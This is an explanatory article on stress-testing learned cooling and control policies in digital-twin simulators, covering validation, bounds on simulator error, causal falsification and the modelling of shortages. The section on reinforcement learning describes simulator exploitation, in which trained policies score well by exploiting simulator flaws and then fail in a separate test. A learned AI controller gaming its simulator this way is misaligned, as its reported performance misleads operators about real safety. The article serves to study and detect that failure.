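# Stress-testing learned control policies in digital twins: shortages, drift and cascading failures

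## What a digital twin stress test is

A digital twin stress test is a trial of an automatic controller in a simulation of the particular plant, network or service it will run. The testers make conditions harsher than normal and set the pass criteria beforehand. The controllers covered here are learned, meaning that a computer derived the control rule from data or by trial and error. The rule is usually a neural network, and an engineer cannot work out from reading it how it will behave. In a simulation, the engineer can overload the cooling, cut the power or break a sensor and watch what the controller does, without risk to the plant. Establishing whether the result carries over to the real plant is harder than running the test.

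### Twins, shadows and models

The name "digital twin" dates from planning work at NASA around 2010, and its meaning has since broadened considerably. The US National Academies' report *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a twin as a virtual representation that mimics a real system's structure, context and behaviour, takes in data from the system as it runs, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Two-way exchange between the system and the twin is central to this definition.

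*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of digital counterpart by how data flow between them and the real thing. A digital model has no automatic link to the real thing, so a person has to enter the data. A digital shadow receives data automatically but sends nothing back. A digital twin has automatic flows in both directions. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a car's design drawing as an example of a model and its dashboard, which tracks speed and mileage, as an example of a shadow.

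The National Academies' definition allows a human to read the simulation's output and then act on the plant, whereas Kritzinger and colleagues' definition requires the return flow to be automatic. Some builders avoid the word "twin" for this reason. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses "shadow" in its title and says it is highly unlikely, given cybersecurity, that such a simulation could control the real system.

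A stress test needs data to flow from the real plant to the simulation, because a simulation that has stopped receiving data describes the plant as it used to be. Flow in the other direction hardly matters, since the controller under test acts on the simulation, not the plant. For this purpose, a digital twin can therefore be defined as a simulation of one particular real system, kept up to date with data from that system. Much published work does not meet even this definition. Kritzinger and colleagues found little literature on true twins and more on models and shadows, and *An Expert Survey on Models and Digital Twins* (2025) summarizes their review as showing that many systems labeled "twins" worked as models or shadows.

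DCVerse, a system that Zhang, Yan and colleagues built for the cooling plant of a working data centre (*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, 2026), does meet the definition. Live sensor data update the simulation, where learned controllers train and each candidate gets a trial run. An expert also checks each one.

### A server room as an example

*DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark from Hewlett Packard Labs for scheduling work across simulated data centres, includes a small cooling controller. The benchmark runs on historical weather and on a computing load that its makers extended from two recorded months to a year. It has no live data link, so it is a model in the sense above, not a twin.

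The *state* of the room is everything about it that affects what happens next, including air temperatures, heat stored in the equipment, the servers' load, and which machines are running. The controller receives only part of this, its *observation*, here six numbers: two that encode the hour of the day, the outdoor temperature, the load on the ordinary processors, the load on the graphics processors, and the previous cooling setpoint. Every 15 minutes the controller picks one of three *actions*: lower the setpoint by 1 °C, leave it, or raise it by 1 °C, within a range such as 18 to 27 °C. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as a simulated day or year.

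After each action the simulator returns a *reward*, a single number that scores the step. In simplified form it is

reward = −(total power ÷ scaling factor) − boundary penalty − heat penalty

where the boundary penalty applies when the setpoint sits too close to the edge of its range, and the heat penalty, which is optional, applies when temperatures inside pass a safe threshold.

The policy's six observations don't include the temperature inside the room. If a chiller failed, the policy's inputs and actions would stay the same until the servers began to shut down. Stress tests are meant to find weaknesses like this, which may do no harm on an ordinary day.

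The arrangement is a *closed loop*, because each action changes the room and therefore the conditions for the next action. A setpoint that is slightly too high at noon leaves extra heat in the racks at one o'clock. Comparing the policy's proposals with the operators' actions in old logs cannot reveal this, since the logs record only the consequences of the operators' actions. The loop also magnifies errors. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that when a robot makes an early mistake, it reaches a state that its training examples did not cover, its next action is worse, and the errors compound.

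### The parts of a test

A test rig has six parts, and data pass through them at every time step.

1. **Outside inputs.** These drive the room, but the policy does not set them: weather, computing load, perhaps the state of the grid.
2. **Model of the system.** From the current state, the outside inputs and the last action, it computes the next state. It may consist of physical equations, of a neural network fitted to logs, or of a mixture, as in DCVerse.
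3. **Sensor layer.** It converts the simulated state into the readings that real instruments would give, with their noise, delays and gaps. A rig without one hands the policy better information than any real room supplies.
4. **Fault injector.** At a chosen moment it breaks or degrades something: a fan stops, a valve sticks, a thermometer freezes at its last value.
5. **Policy.** It takes the readings and returns an action. Other controllers often stand between it and the machinery. In the building trials that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, the policy recommends setpoints to the existing controls and returns command to them when it has no safe action. A rig that leaves those controls out tests a different arrangement.
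6. **Scoring.** It applies the pass criteria, for instance that no rack exceeds its temperature limit for more than five minutes. The reward from training is a poor substitute, because a large saving in power can offset a short spell of dangerous heat.

A *scenario* fixes everything that could vary between runs: the starting state, the outside inputs, the faults and their timing, and the random seed.

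Each part can differ from reality. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the real system, into gaps of observation, action, transition and reward. In the server room, these correspond to the sensor layer, the path from the policy's command to the machinery, the model, and the scoring. The division is useful because different gaps need different repairs. *Physical AI* notes that calibrating the interface fixes a delayed command, while a physical effect missing from the model requires a better model.

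### Where a shortage, a drift and a cascade enter

Suppose the afternoon is very hot and every server is busy, and the room produces more heat than the chillers can remove. This *shortage* enters through the outside inputs, but it has an effect only if the model limits cooling capacity. Without that limit, almost any policy would pass. Real operators have had to ration computing. When one of Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia overheated, engineers throttled services and moved customers' traffic elsewhere while they worked to bring more cooling online, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*. The DCcluster-Opt cooling controller could not throttle services or move traffic. Once the chillers are at full capacity, lowering the setpoint has no effect, and the test would measure only how long the room takes to overheat.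 A test of rationing needs a policy with some control over the computing load.

A *drift* is slower and can enter in several places. Dirt on a heat exchanger changes the model's parameters, new hardware changes the load, and an ageing thermometer changes the sensor layer. The policy may also depend on training conditions. DCcluster-Opt rescales the six observations using their average and spread during training, and stores those figures with the policy. A summer hotter than any in the training data therefore gives the network inputs outside the range it was trained on.

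For a *cascade*, the fault injector supplies only the first failure and the model has to produce the rest. A cascade hit a Google Cloud site in the Netherlands in July 2026. ServerNews' *Зона недоступности*, a Russian trade-press account that draws on Google's incident report, describes the sequence: a fault on the external grid upset the power distribution equipment, part of the site's systems went down, cooling failed, the halls heated up fast, and staff switched off servers, storage and network switches to prevent damage. The disruption lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes. A simulator that treats the electrical supply and the chillers as unrelated cannot reproduce this sequence, however many faults the testers inject. Cascades are therefore harder to model than shortages, because the links between subsystems have to be right and ordinary operation seldom exercises them.

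### Why policies from reinforcement learning need this testing

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to produce such a policy by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts the policy so that actions with good consequences become more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is the expected sum of future rewards,

J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where π is the policy, Rₜ the reward at step t, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The cooling controller in DCcluster-Opt uses γ = 0.99. With steps of 15 minutes, a penalty one day ahead keeps about 38% of its weight, and a penalty one week ahead about 0.1%. Training therefore gives the policy almost no reason to avoid damage that builds up over weeks.

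Learning by trial and error can take too long on real equipment. The same controller trained for two million steps, which would take 57 years in a real room. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) notes that data centre operators cannot run thousands of practice episodes when each one represents a year. Mistakes on real equipment are also dangerous, as Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*. Developers therefore usually train controllers in a simulator, and often evaluate them in the same one.

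Training searches for policies that score well in the simulator, and some policies score well only because the simulator is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call this simulator exploitation and say that powerful training methods inevitably exploit even minor inaccuracies.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published neural-network simulator of a four-legged robot and trained walking policies in three of the rebuilt versions. Inside their own simulators, these policies earned returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for a policy from the original published simulator. He then ran all four in a separate physics simulation. The three policies from the rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, while the policy from the original fell in 10% of them. The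 rebuilt simulators had been fitted to 10,000 rows of walking data that contained no falls, and at most 0.2% of their own episodes ended in a fall. This is an extreme case, because Singh had a tiny fraction of the original training data and names design flaws in his rebuilt versions. He also tested the policies in another simulator, not on a robot. But the problem is not specific to legged robots. The logs of a well-run server room contain very few instances of overheating, so a simulator fitted to them has little basis for predicting it.

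### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification checks that the program correctly solves the chosen equations. Calibration adjusts uncertain parameters until the output matches recorded data; the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) lists this task as an "inverse problem". Validation checks how well the model represents the real world for a stated use. A simulator of the server room might solve its heat equations correctly, match last winter's power bills after tuning, and still be useless for predicting a chiller failure in August.

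Singh's audit shows the three as separate jobs. To verify his rebuilt neural simulator, he confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients equalled those of the published code exactly. To calibrate the separate physics model, he chose four constants, friction among them, from a grid of 108 combinations, using eight recorded episodes, and then froze them. For validation he turned to held-out recordings. When he replayed the recorded commands, the physics model beat a forecast of "no change" up to 24 steps, about half a second, but by 100 steps it was doing worse. Yet the original authors' policy, running in closed loop, fell in only 1 of 80 episodes of the same model. The replay and the closed-loop run are different tests, and a simulator can do badly on one and well on the other. (The recordings came from yet another simulator, so the audit illustrates the procedure and does not validate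 anything against hardware.)

Matching real totals is also weak evidence that a simulator is reliable. Feldkamp and colleagues give the example of a forest-fire simulation that predicts the right number of burned trees but the wrong direction of spread, making it worthless for deciding where to put firefighters. A cooling simulator could likewise predict monthly energy use correctly but misidentify the hottest rack. The National Research Council warns that even a highly detailed model does not necessarily predict accurately.

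Stress tests are also hard to validate because they consist largely of what the National Research Council calls "extrapolative prediction", meaning statements about conditions outside those of the validation effort. The Council notes that the discrepancy between a model and the true system is difficult to estimate without relevant physical observations. Operators have plenty of data from ordinary days but little from disasters, so validation tends to be weakest for the most severe scenarios. Validation also goes out of date, and the National Academies want it to be continual because the plant, its sensors and the decisions at stake all change.

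### The question for the evidence

The National Academies' committee repeatedly heard that publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence of their success, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployed cooling controllers has not kept pace with the algorithms. An operator needs evidence of whether a twin predicts a policy's absolute performance in the real system, ranks competing policies in the right order, and shows how those policies fail.

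A twin can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Suppose the limit in the server room is 27 °C, and the twin predicts peaks of 24 °C under policy A and 26 °C under policy B, while the real room would reach 28 °C and 30 °C. The twin ranks the policies correctly, which is enough to choose between them, but it passes both when both would breach the limit in the real room. Or suppose the twin predicts the peaks correctly but shows the whole room warming over an hour, when in reality one rack overheats in five minutes. An operator who planned the emergency response around the twin would arrive 55 minutes late.

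## What theory says a simulator can and cannot prove

An engineer can measure a twin's one-step error by starting it from the room's state at noon and comparing its forecast for 12:15 with the sensor readings. The twin's error over months of running a policy is harder to determine. The simulation lemma, a 2002 result in reinforcement learning, uses the one-step error to calculate an upper bound on the long-run error.

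### From one-step error to error in value

A policy's *value* is the discounted sum J(π) when the system starts from a given state. Write V for the value in the real system and V̂ for the value of the same policy in the simulator. For rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give in slightly different notation, is

|V − V̂| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

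where γ is the discount factor, ρ is the simulator's largest error in the expected reward of any state, and ε is its largest error in predicting the next state. The lemma measures ε as a *total variation* distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the simulator's forecast into the true distribution. It is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they have nothing in common.

With γ = 0.99, perfect simulator rewards (ρ = 0), and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99. A policy that earns the full reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so values range from 0 to 100. The lemma therefore allows a twin that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step to be wrong by as much as 99 points on that scale.

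Part of this is slack in the proof. The original argument adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so that after 150 steps it has counted 150%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two distributions instead. At least 99% of it survives each step, so at least 0.99ᵗ is left after t steps, and the bound becomes

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

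In the example this comes to 49.75. No formula that uses only these quantities can give a smaller bound, because a gap of that size can occur. A machine might earn 1 per step while it runs, for instance. The twin assumes the machine never breaks down and predicts a value of 100. The real machine has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down permanently and earning nothing more, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The twin overstates the machine's value by a factor of about two, even though its one-step forecasts are right 99% of the time.

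An operator would notice this mistake quickly, since with 15-minute steps the machine lasts 25 hours on average. A rarer failure is more worrying. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 per step, or one breakdown every 104 days on average. The twin still predicts a value of 100, and the true value is 99.0. They are this close because discounting gives almost no weight to anything beyond a week. Over a year of 35,040 steps, the twin predicts no chance of a breakdown, while the real machine has a 97% chance of one. Reporting only discounted value can therefore hide the failures a stress test is meant to find. The probability of failure over a stated period is a better measure.

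The theoretical guarantee on a simulator's accuracy weakens as the simulation runs longer. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on simulators for machine-learning agents, proves that if the error per step is at most ε, the simulated and real distributions differ by at most Hε after H steps, capped at 1, the largest possible difference. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the bound reaches 1 after 10,000 steps and no longer rules anything out.

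It is also hard to guarantee that a simulator will rank two policies correctly. The same paper shows that the simulator is sure to pick the best candidate if that candidate's true lead exceeds twice the error in value. With an error of 49.75, the lead would have to exceed 99.5 points. This worst case assumes that the twin overestimates one policy's value and underestimates the other's. Often the errors will be in the same direction, as with a twin that predicts peaks 4 °C too low under every policy, and then they cancel in the comparison. The bound does not account for this, so rankings may well be more reliable in practice than it guarantees.

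### Small errors that grow

Total variation is a strict measure of error for a quantity like temperature. If a twin always forecasts a single exact value that is 0.01 °C too warm, it never matches the true value, so its error is 1, the maximum. Dann and colleagues consider total variation too strong for continuous states and prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far the forecast is from the truth.

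A bound built on distance needs a further assumption, that small differences do not grow too fast. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves one for systems without randomness, on the condition that

γL(1 + K) < 1

where L is the most by which the system can multiply a small difference in one step, and K is the most by which the policy's action can change per unit of change in the state. At γ = 0.99, L(1 + K) has to stay below about 1.01. A room that drifts back towards its setpoint after a disturbance might qualify. A circuit breaker does not, because a load just under its limit and a load just over it lead to quite different futures. Nor does the DCcluster-Opt cooling controller, which jumps between three fixed actions: near a switching point, a tiny change in a reading changes the action completely. Cascades consist largely of such jumps, so this kind of guarantee is missing where an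 operator would most want it.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates two sources of the error at each step. A *response error* is a mistake about what the system does in its present state. A *state-displacement error* arises because the simulator already has the system in the wrong state. A live data link helps with displacement only up to the present, because each new set of readings corrects the twin's state to match the room's. When the testers simulate a chiller failure that has not happened, there are no readings to correct the twin, and displacement builds up as it would in any other simulator.

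### Why a good fit to routine data says little about stress

The lemma uses the largest error in any state, but engineers usually have only the average error over their logs, which can be much smaller.

Dann and colleagues bound the twin's error along the policy's path with a coverage constant, κ. It is the smallest number such that no combination of state and action occurs more than κ times as often under the policy as in the data. The twin's average error along the policy's path is then at most κ times its average error on the data.

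Suppose the server room is above 27 °C for 0.05% of the logged hours, but would be above it 5% of the time under a new energy-saving policy. Suppose also that the twin is perfect below 27 °C and completely wrong above it. Its average one-step error is then 0.0005 on the logs and 0.05 along the new policy's path, a hundred times greater. The lemma still holds if the largest error anywhere is replaced by the average error along the policy's own path. An engineer who used the average from the logs instead would get a bound of about 5 points out of 100. The correct average gives 495, which rules nothing out because the scale stops at 100. If the logs contain no hours above 27 °C, κ is infinite and the guarantee is void.

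There are good reasons to expect this pattern. A policy that behaved like the old controller would save nothing, so the new one takes the room into states the old one avoided, perhaps closer to the temperature limit. A fitted model is likely to be least accurate in those states because, as Zhang and colleagues note, data gathered under routine rule-based control cover only a small part of the possible states and actions. A stress test pushes the room even further from the states those data cover.

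Dann and colleagues propose training a second policy to seek out the regions where the simulator is most wrong. Its reward is the simulator's one-step error, and the simulator is then refit on the data it collects. On continuous control tasks, this cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. However, the error-seeking policy has to act in the real system, because measuring the simulator's error requires comparing its predictions with what actually happens. That is feasible on a test bench, but few operators would allow it in a working data hall.

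They also argue that a simulator needs to reproduce only the values of the policies that matter, not every trajectory, and can ignore any detail that does not affect reward. This is sensible for training but riskier for a stress test, because a simulator can get every policy's average reward right and still get the length of the hot spells wrong.

### Pessimistic models

Developers who train policies from logs alone have a partial remedy, which is to make the simulator deliberately gloomy about unfamiliar conditions. *MOPO* (2020) lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

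penalised reward = r − λu

where r is the ordinary reward, u is the model's uncertainty about that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The uncertainty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, typically comes from fitting several models to the same data and seeing how much they disagree. *MOReL* (2020) takes a blunter approach. When the policy tries something unfamiliar, the simulated system halts for good and collects a fixed negative reward.

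Zhang and colleagues write out the bounds that follow from the halting rule. Let Vₚ be a policy's value in the pessimistic model and V its value in the real system. Then

Vₚ ≤ V + 2RD/(1 − γ) + 2γRε/(1 − γ)²

Vₚ ≥ V − 2RD/(1 − γ) − 2γRε/(1 − γ)² − 2R·E[γᵀ]/(1 − γ)

where R is the largest size of a reward, D is the mismatch between the simulated and real starting conditions, ε is the one-step error as before, and T is the step at which the policy first enters unfamiliar territory. Zhang and colleagues take ε over all states and actions, but the familiar ones are enough, since the halt replaces the model everywhere else.

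The first inequality limits how far the pessimistic model can overrate a policy, so a good score in it is some evidence for the policy. A bad score is harder to interpret because of the extra term in the second inequality. That term is negligible if the policy reaches unfamiliar states after 1,000 steps, but it is about 181 if the policy reaches them after 10, on a scale that now runs from −100 to 100. Stress scenarios take the system into unfamiliar states almost at once, so nearly every policy would fail in a pessimistic model, and the results would not distinguish good policies from bad ones. The other terms are also no tighter than before. With ε = 0.01, the model-error term alone is 198.

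It is also unclear how to recognise conditions that the logs don't cover. The penalty in the theory behind *MOPO* depends on the policy's value in the real system, which is unknown in advance. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that, in practice, disagreement among models is used instead. But models fitted to the same logs can agree and all be wrong. If the logs contain no chiller failures, the models may all predict that the room stays cool when a chiller fails.

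### Why logs cannot certify a twin

The argument so far has assumed that an engineer can measure the twin's one-step error. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026; first posted as a preprint in 2023) shows that logs may not be enough to measure it.

A twin is called *interventionally correct* if, for almost every starting observation and every sequence of actions, its distribution of outcomes equals the one the real system would produce under the same actions. Such a twin would give the right value and failure rate for any policy that acts on the observations in the model, even if it could not predict any single run.

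Their example is a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends one with old pads into a skid. Drivers know how old their pads are, so those with old pads avoid braking hard. The log does not record pad age, so hard braking looks effective in it. As a result, a twin that accurately models the whole fleet appears wrong, while one that models only new pads matches the log well. Pad age is a *confounder*, something that influences both the action chosen and the outcome. A server room could have one too, for instance if operators raise the setpoint only when they know a technician has just cleaned the heat exchangers.

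More data of the same kind would not help, because a log records only the consequences of the actions people took. If people sometimes depart from a given sequence of actions, two different worlds could produce the same log, even an infinite one, but differ in what the sequence would have done in the cases where people departed from it. Cornish and colleagues stress that this result is standard in causal inference but seems less well known among people who build twins.

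Certification therefore needs an extra assumption. In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, Laudy (2026) states one such assumption, that the twin's error for an untried action is at most its error for the tried action plus an "extrapolation penalty". The penalty is probably small between two similar doses of one drug and may be large between a drug and surgery. By the same reasoning, if a twin is accurate for a setpoint of 24 °C, engineers can place some trust in it at 25 °C, but much less when the action is to shut down half the servers. Laudy also notes that engineers can test a twin's accuracy one step at a time, but not how the steps combine over a long run.

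### A test that can refute a twin

Logs can still show that a twin is wrong. Cornish and colleagues extend bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Their method uses the recorded outcome where the logged actions match the sequence under study. Everywhere else, it substitutes the lowest possible outcome to get a lower bound on the average, and the highest possible outcome to get an upper bound. The true average must lie between the two, whatever the hidden confounders are.

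Suppose the peak temperature in the server room always lies between 20 and 40 °C. Operators followed a certain sequence of setpoints on 70% of comparable days, and the peak on those days averaged 25 °C. If they had followed it on every comparable day, the average peak would have been between 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 20 = 23.5 °C and 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 40 = 29.5 °C. A twin that predicts an average peak of 31 °C for that sequence must therefore be wrong, but one that predicts 28 °C could be right, even though the logged average was 25 °C.

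The width of the interval, as a share of the full range, is the probability that the logged actions don't match the sequence, which is 30% here. If operators had followed the sequence on only 5% of days, the interval would run from 20.25 to 39.25 °C and nearly any prediction would pass the test. Logged actions rarely match a long sequence from start to finish, so Manski's original bounds become very wide. The newer method narrows them by also conditioning on what happened along the way. For example, it can consider only patients whose blood pressure stayed low, for whom doctors may well have chosen the same treatments. Cornish and colleagues prove that tightening their bounds further requires additional assumptions.

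They tried the test on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They call Pulse a twin, although it had no live link to the patients. The data covered the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 people with sepsis. Each hour's treatment was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used 583 patients to choose the hypotheses and the other 11,094 to test them. Each of the 1,442 hypotheses stated that, for a particular treatment and group of patients, Pulse's average for some quantity was either no lower than the lower bound or no higher than the upper one. To test them, the researchers ran 26,115 simulated patients.

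The test rejected 85 hypotheses, with at most a 5% chance of any false rejection. A less conservative method rejected 281. Manski's original bounds rejected 22 of 690, about half the rate.

| Quantity | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium in the blood | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium in the blood | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |
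| Heart rate | 162 | 0 |
| Respiration rate | 172 | 0 |

Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. This pattern is more useful to a developer than an overall accuracy score because it shows where to look for faults.

Simply comparing the simulator's output with the records would have been misleading. In one pair of cases, both about blood bicarbonate, the output was closer to the recorded average in the case the test refuted than in the one it did not refute.

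Two details of the set-up limit what the rejections mean. The version of Pulse in the study lets the user set a patient's starting heart rate, blood pressure and respiration rate, but starts blood chemistry and skin temperature at default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern quantities that began at a default. Pulse as used was wrong about these quantities, but the cause could be the starting values rather than how the simulated body responds to treatment. The test also clipped each outcome to the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles of a small sample, so it could not measure how extreme the extreme cases were. A stress tester would do better to use a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the room breached its limit.

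### What randomised actions restore

If a coin toss decides the action, no hidden factor can influence the choice, so the outcomes after each action show what that action does. An engineer can compare them directly with the twin's predictions. Laudy recommends checking twins against trial results, because if a twin fits the treated and untreated groups in the ordinary records but misses the effect measured in a trial, its predictions probably do not carry over from one action to the other.

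Randomisation does not solve the coverage problem. With 25 possible actions an hour, there are 390,625 treatment sequences over four hours, and a trial could test only a handful. A trial also covers only the conditions in which someone agreed to run it. An operator might choose randomly between 24 and 25 °C on a mild day, but probably wouldn't during a chiller failure.

Hidden confounders are generally much less of a problem for machines than for hospitals. A doctor sees things that never reach the database, whereas an automatic controller acts on sensor readings, and if the log holds all of those readings there is no confounding. Cornish and colleagues prove that confounding cannot arise where the recorded history fully determines what happens next, an assumption they consider reasonable in some engineering settings. Confounding can still arise when people override controllers, which they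 do especially in emergencies, and most records of stressed states come from emergencies. A controller that follows a fixed rule also has the coverage problem in an extreme form, because it never tries a second action in the same circumstances.

Even without confounding, old logs are an inefficient way to judge a new policy. The usual method gives more weight to the logged actions that the new policy favours. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) explains that when the old and new policies differ a lot, these weights become extreme and the estimate very noisy. If the new policy always picks an action that the old one took one time in ten, only 1 in 10,000 logged episodes will match it over four steps.

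### How weak the test is when data are few

The test adds a safety margin for sampling error to each side of the comparison:

margin = range × √(ln(2/α)/2n)

where n is the number of comparable episodes and α is the accepted risk of a false rejection. In the server room the range is 20 °C. At α = 0.05 the margin is 2.7 °C with 100 logged days and 8.6 °C with 10. Simulated days are cheap, and 10,000 of them add only 0.3 °C. With 100 logged days, then, the twin's average peak has to exceed 32.5 °C before the test rejects it, although the logged average was 25 °C. With 10 days it has to exceed 38.4 °C, on a scale that stops at 40. Testing many hypotheses at once widens the margins again, and rare failures need far more data than averages do.

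A twin that passes the test may be accurate, or there may have been too little data to reveal its errors. A pass therefore means little unless the width of the bounds and the size of the margins are also reported. In the states that matter most in a stress test, the operators may never have taken the actions in question, in which case the procedure rejects nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent and come from the same distribution. This is plausible for thousands of separate patients, but less so for a hundred summer days in one server room, which share the same ageing chillers and dirty filters. Those days carry less information than a hundred patients do, so the true margins are wider than the formula gives. Cornish and colleagues add that conditions must not change between the test and the twin's use.

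## Simulation experiments with limited capacity

Because operating logs contain few shortages, much of the evidence on how learned policies handle them comes from simulators, where engineers set the capacity limit. The results depend on how they model that limit.

### How to model a shortage

*DataCenterGym* (Pathak, Biswas and Roy, 2026) gives the equations of a simulator with several kinds of limit. The simulator represents 20 server clusters at four hypothetical sites, in Seattle, Phoenix, Chicago and Dallas, and has no live link to a real data centre.

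The simplest limit is a hard cap:

cooling power = min(maximum cooling power, power the local controller requests)

Cooling at the Chicago site is limited to 0.30 MW. Once it reaches that limit, the actuator is *saturated*, which can distort later results because the controller's request includes a running sum of past temperature errors. In the equation as printed, that sum can grow but never shrink, so cooling would stay high after a hot spell and the next one would start from a colder room than it should. Testers should check for this, because it makes a second shortage look milder than the first.

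Insufficient cooling can also reduce computing capacity. In DataCenterGym, servers are throttled above 32 °C to protect the hardware, and their capacity falls linearly to a floor at 35 °C. At the Seattle site the floor is 20% of normal capacity, so at 33.5 °C the servers run at 60%. Jobs that don't fit wait in a queue. Pathak and colleagues chose these thresholds to produce throttling in a model with one temperature per site, and they don't present them as real hardware limits.

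Computing and cooling also draw on a shared budget of electricity:

power available next step = power available now − computing − cooling + supply from the grid

A policy that uses more power for cooling therefore leaves less for the servers. But in this equation, unused power carries over to the next step, as if the site had a battery. A policy could learn to save power before a shortage, which a site without storage cannot do. For such a site, the limit should apply separately to each step.

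A ramp limit restricts how fast a setting can change. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, apply ramp limits to a model of the cooling plant at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their controller is a conventional optimiser with no learning. It may change the water flow by at most 50 kg/s and the supply temperature by at most 1 °C every ten minutes. These limits reduce the simulated energy saving from 30.1% to 27.8%. The returning water exceeded the 42 °C target at nine of 47,186 time steps, each time with the pumps already at their maximum of 420 kg/s. Because the optimiser may break the ramp limit when the water would otherwise get too hot, the experiment does not show what happens when pumps cannot speed up in time.

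The numbers in a scenario should come from real shortages where possible. *PowerSlider* (2026) gives the terms of several American programmes in which large customers cut their electricity use on request. One, run by the Californian utility PG&E, gives 15 to 30 minutes' notice of events, which last up to six hours and happen at most ten times a month. Customers must be able to drop to at least 15% below their peak. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports a field trial in Phoenix where the target for a cluster of 256 graphics processors was a 25% power cut held for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The trial also re-enacted an emergency with a 15% cut followed by a further 10%, and a tester could copy either profile directly.

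Experimenters can also set the severity by choosing how often the limit should bind. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) tests a learned policy that decides how much power a 1,100 MW data centre requests from the grid. The researchers lowered the simulated power lines' ratings to 78% of normal, which made the grid operator curtail the data centre about 3% of the time.

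### Why trouble is sudden near the limit

Suppose a single server can handle 100 requests a second on average. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue (Poisson arrivals and exponential service times), the mean delay, including the service itself, is

mean delay = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the server's capacity and λ the arrival rate, both per second.

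| Arrivals per second | Mean delay | Average number of requests present | Approximate time for the queue to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 ms | 4 | 1 second |
| 95 | 200 ms | 19 | 16 seconds |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 | 7 minutes |

Going from 95 to 99 arrivals a second adds about 4% to the load and makes the delay five times longer. The delay also rises sharply when capacity is cut close to the arrival rate. With 80 arrivals a second, a cut from 100 to 90 doubles the delay to 100 ms, but a cut to 81 raises it to one second. At a capacity of 80 or below, the queue grows without limit. Finding little harm from a 10% cut in capacity is therefore poor evidence about the effect of a 20% cut.

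The last column matters when choosing how long to run a test. A one-minute run that starts with an empty queue at 99 arrivals a second will usually understate the delay, because the queue has not had time to build up. A run can also end before a backlog clears. If arrivals reach 110 a second for ten minutes, 6,000 requests pile up, and after arrivals fall back to 80 a second the server needs another five minutes to clear them.

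Small errors in a twin's capacity also cause large errors in its predicted delay near the limit. If the twin's capacity is set to 100 arrivals a second and the real server can handle only 96, the predicted delay is off by 12.5 ms at 80 arrivals a second. At 95 arrivals a second, the twin predicts a delay of 200 ms, but the real delay is one second.

DataCenterGym shows a similar sharp change as load increases. Pathak and colleagues varied the arrival of jobs from half to three times the normal rate. At the normal rate, no policy caused any throttling. Under a simple rule that sends each job to the least-loaded cluster, congestion rose sharply at about 1.6 times the normal rate, and the servers began to throttle above that rate. Temperatures stayed lower under a controller that plans ahead using the simulator's equations, partly because it limited how much work it admitted. The published metrics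 don't count refused jobs, so it is unclear how much work this controller turned away. A test of rationing needs to include refused work in a policy's score. None of these controllers was learned, and Pathak and colleagues leave sharp surges and sustained overload to future work.

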